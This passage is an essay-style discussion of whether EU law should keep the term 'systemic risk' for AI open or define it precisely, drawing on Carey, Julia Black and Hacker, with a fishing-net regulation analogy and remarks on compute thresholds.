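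Some of the vagueness may be worth keeping. Legislators could not have listed every danger of chatbots in 2021, and the Digital Services Act could later cover ChatGPT's search function partly because the Act's categories of harm were broad. In an example Carey retells, the EU regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, which was expected to protect stocks. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, because this removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. A very precise definition of AI risk could go out of date in the same way.

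But leaving the term open has drawbacks too. Carey draws on the legal scholar Julia Black, who observed that detailed rules make it hard for regulators to adapt, but he adds that with loose rules, companies cannot tell what the law will require. An open term also leaves providers to settle much of its meaning themselves. Hacker and colleagues reject the idea that people will know a systemic risk when they see one, because it gives almost no practical guidance, but they still want duties that can adapt to new combinations of technology.

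The law can keep the basic meaning of "systemic risk" fixed while the examples and thresholds change. The Commission can already adjust the compute threshold without new legislation, and the AI Office can draw providers' attention to new dangers. A new kind of chatbot may create a new way to disrupt an election, and regulators need room to respond to it, but they can do so without leaving open whether "systemic" means that a harm is large, that it comes from widespread use, or that it spreads from one organisation to the next.
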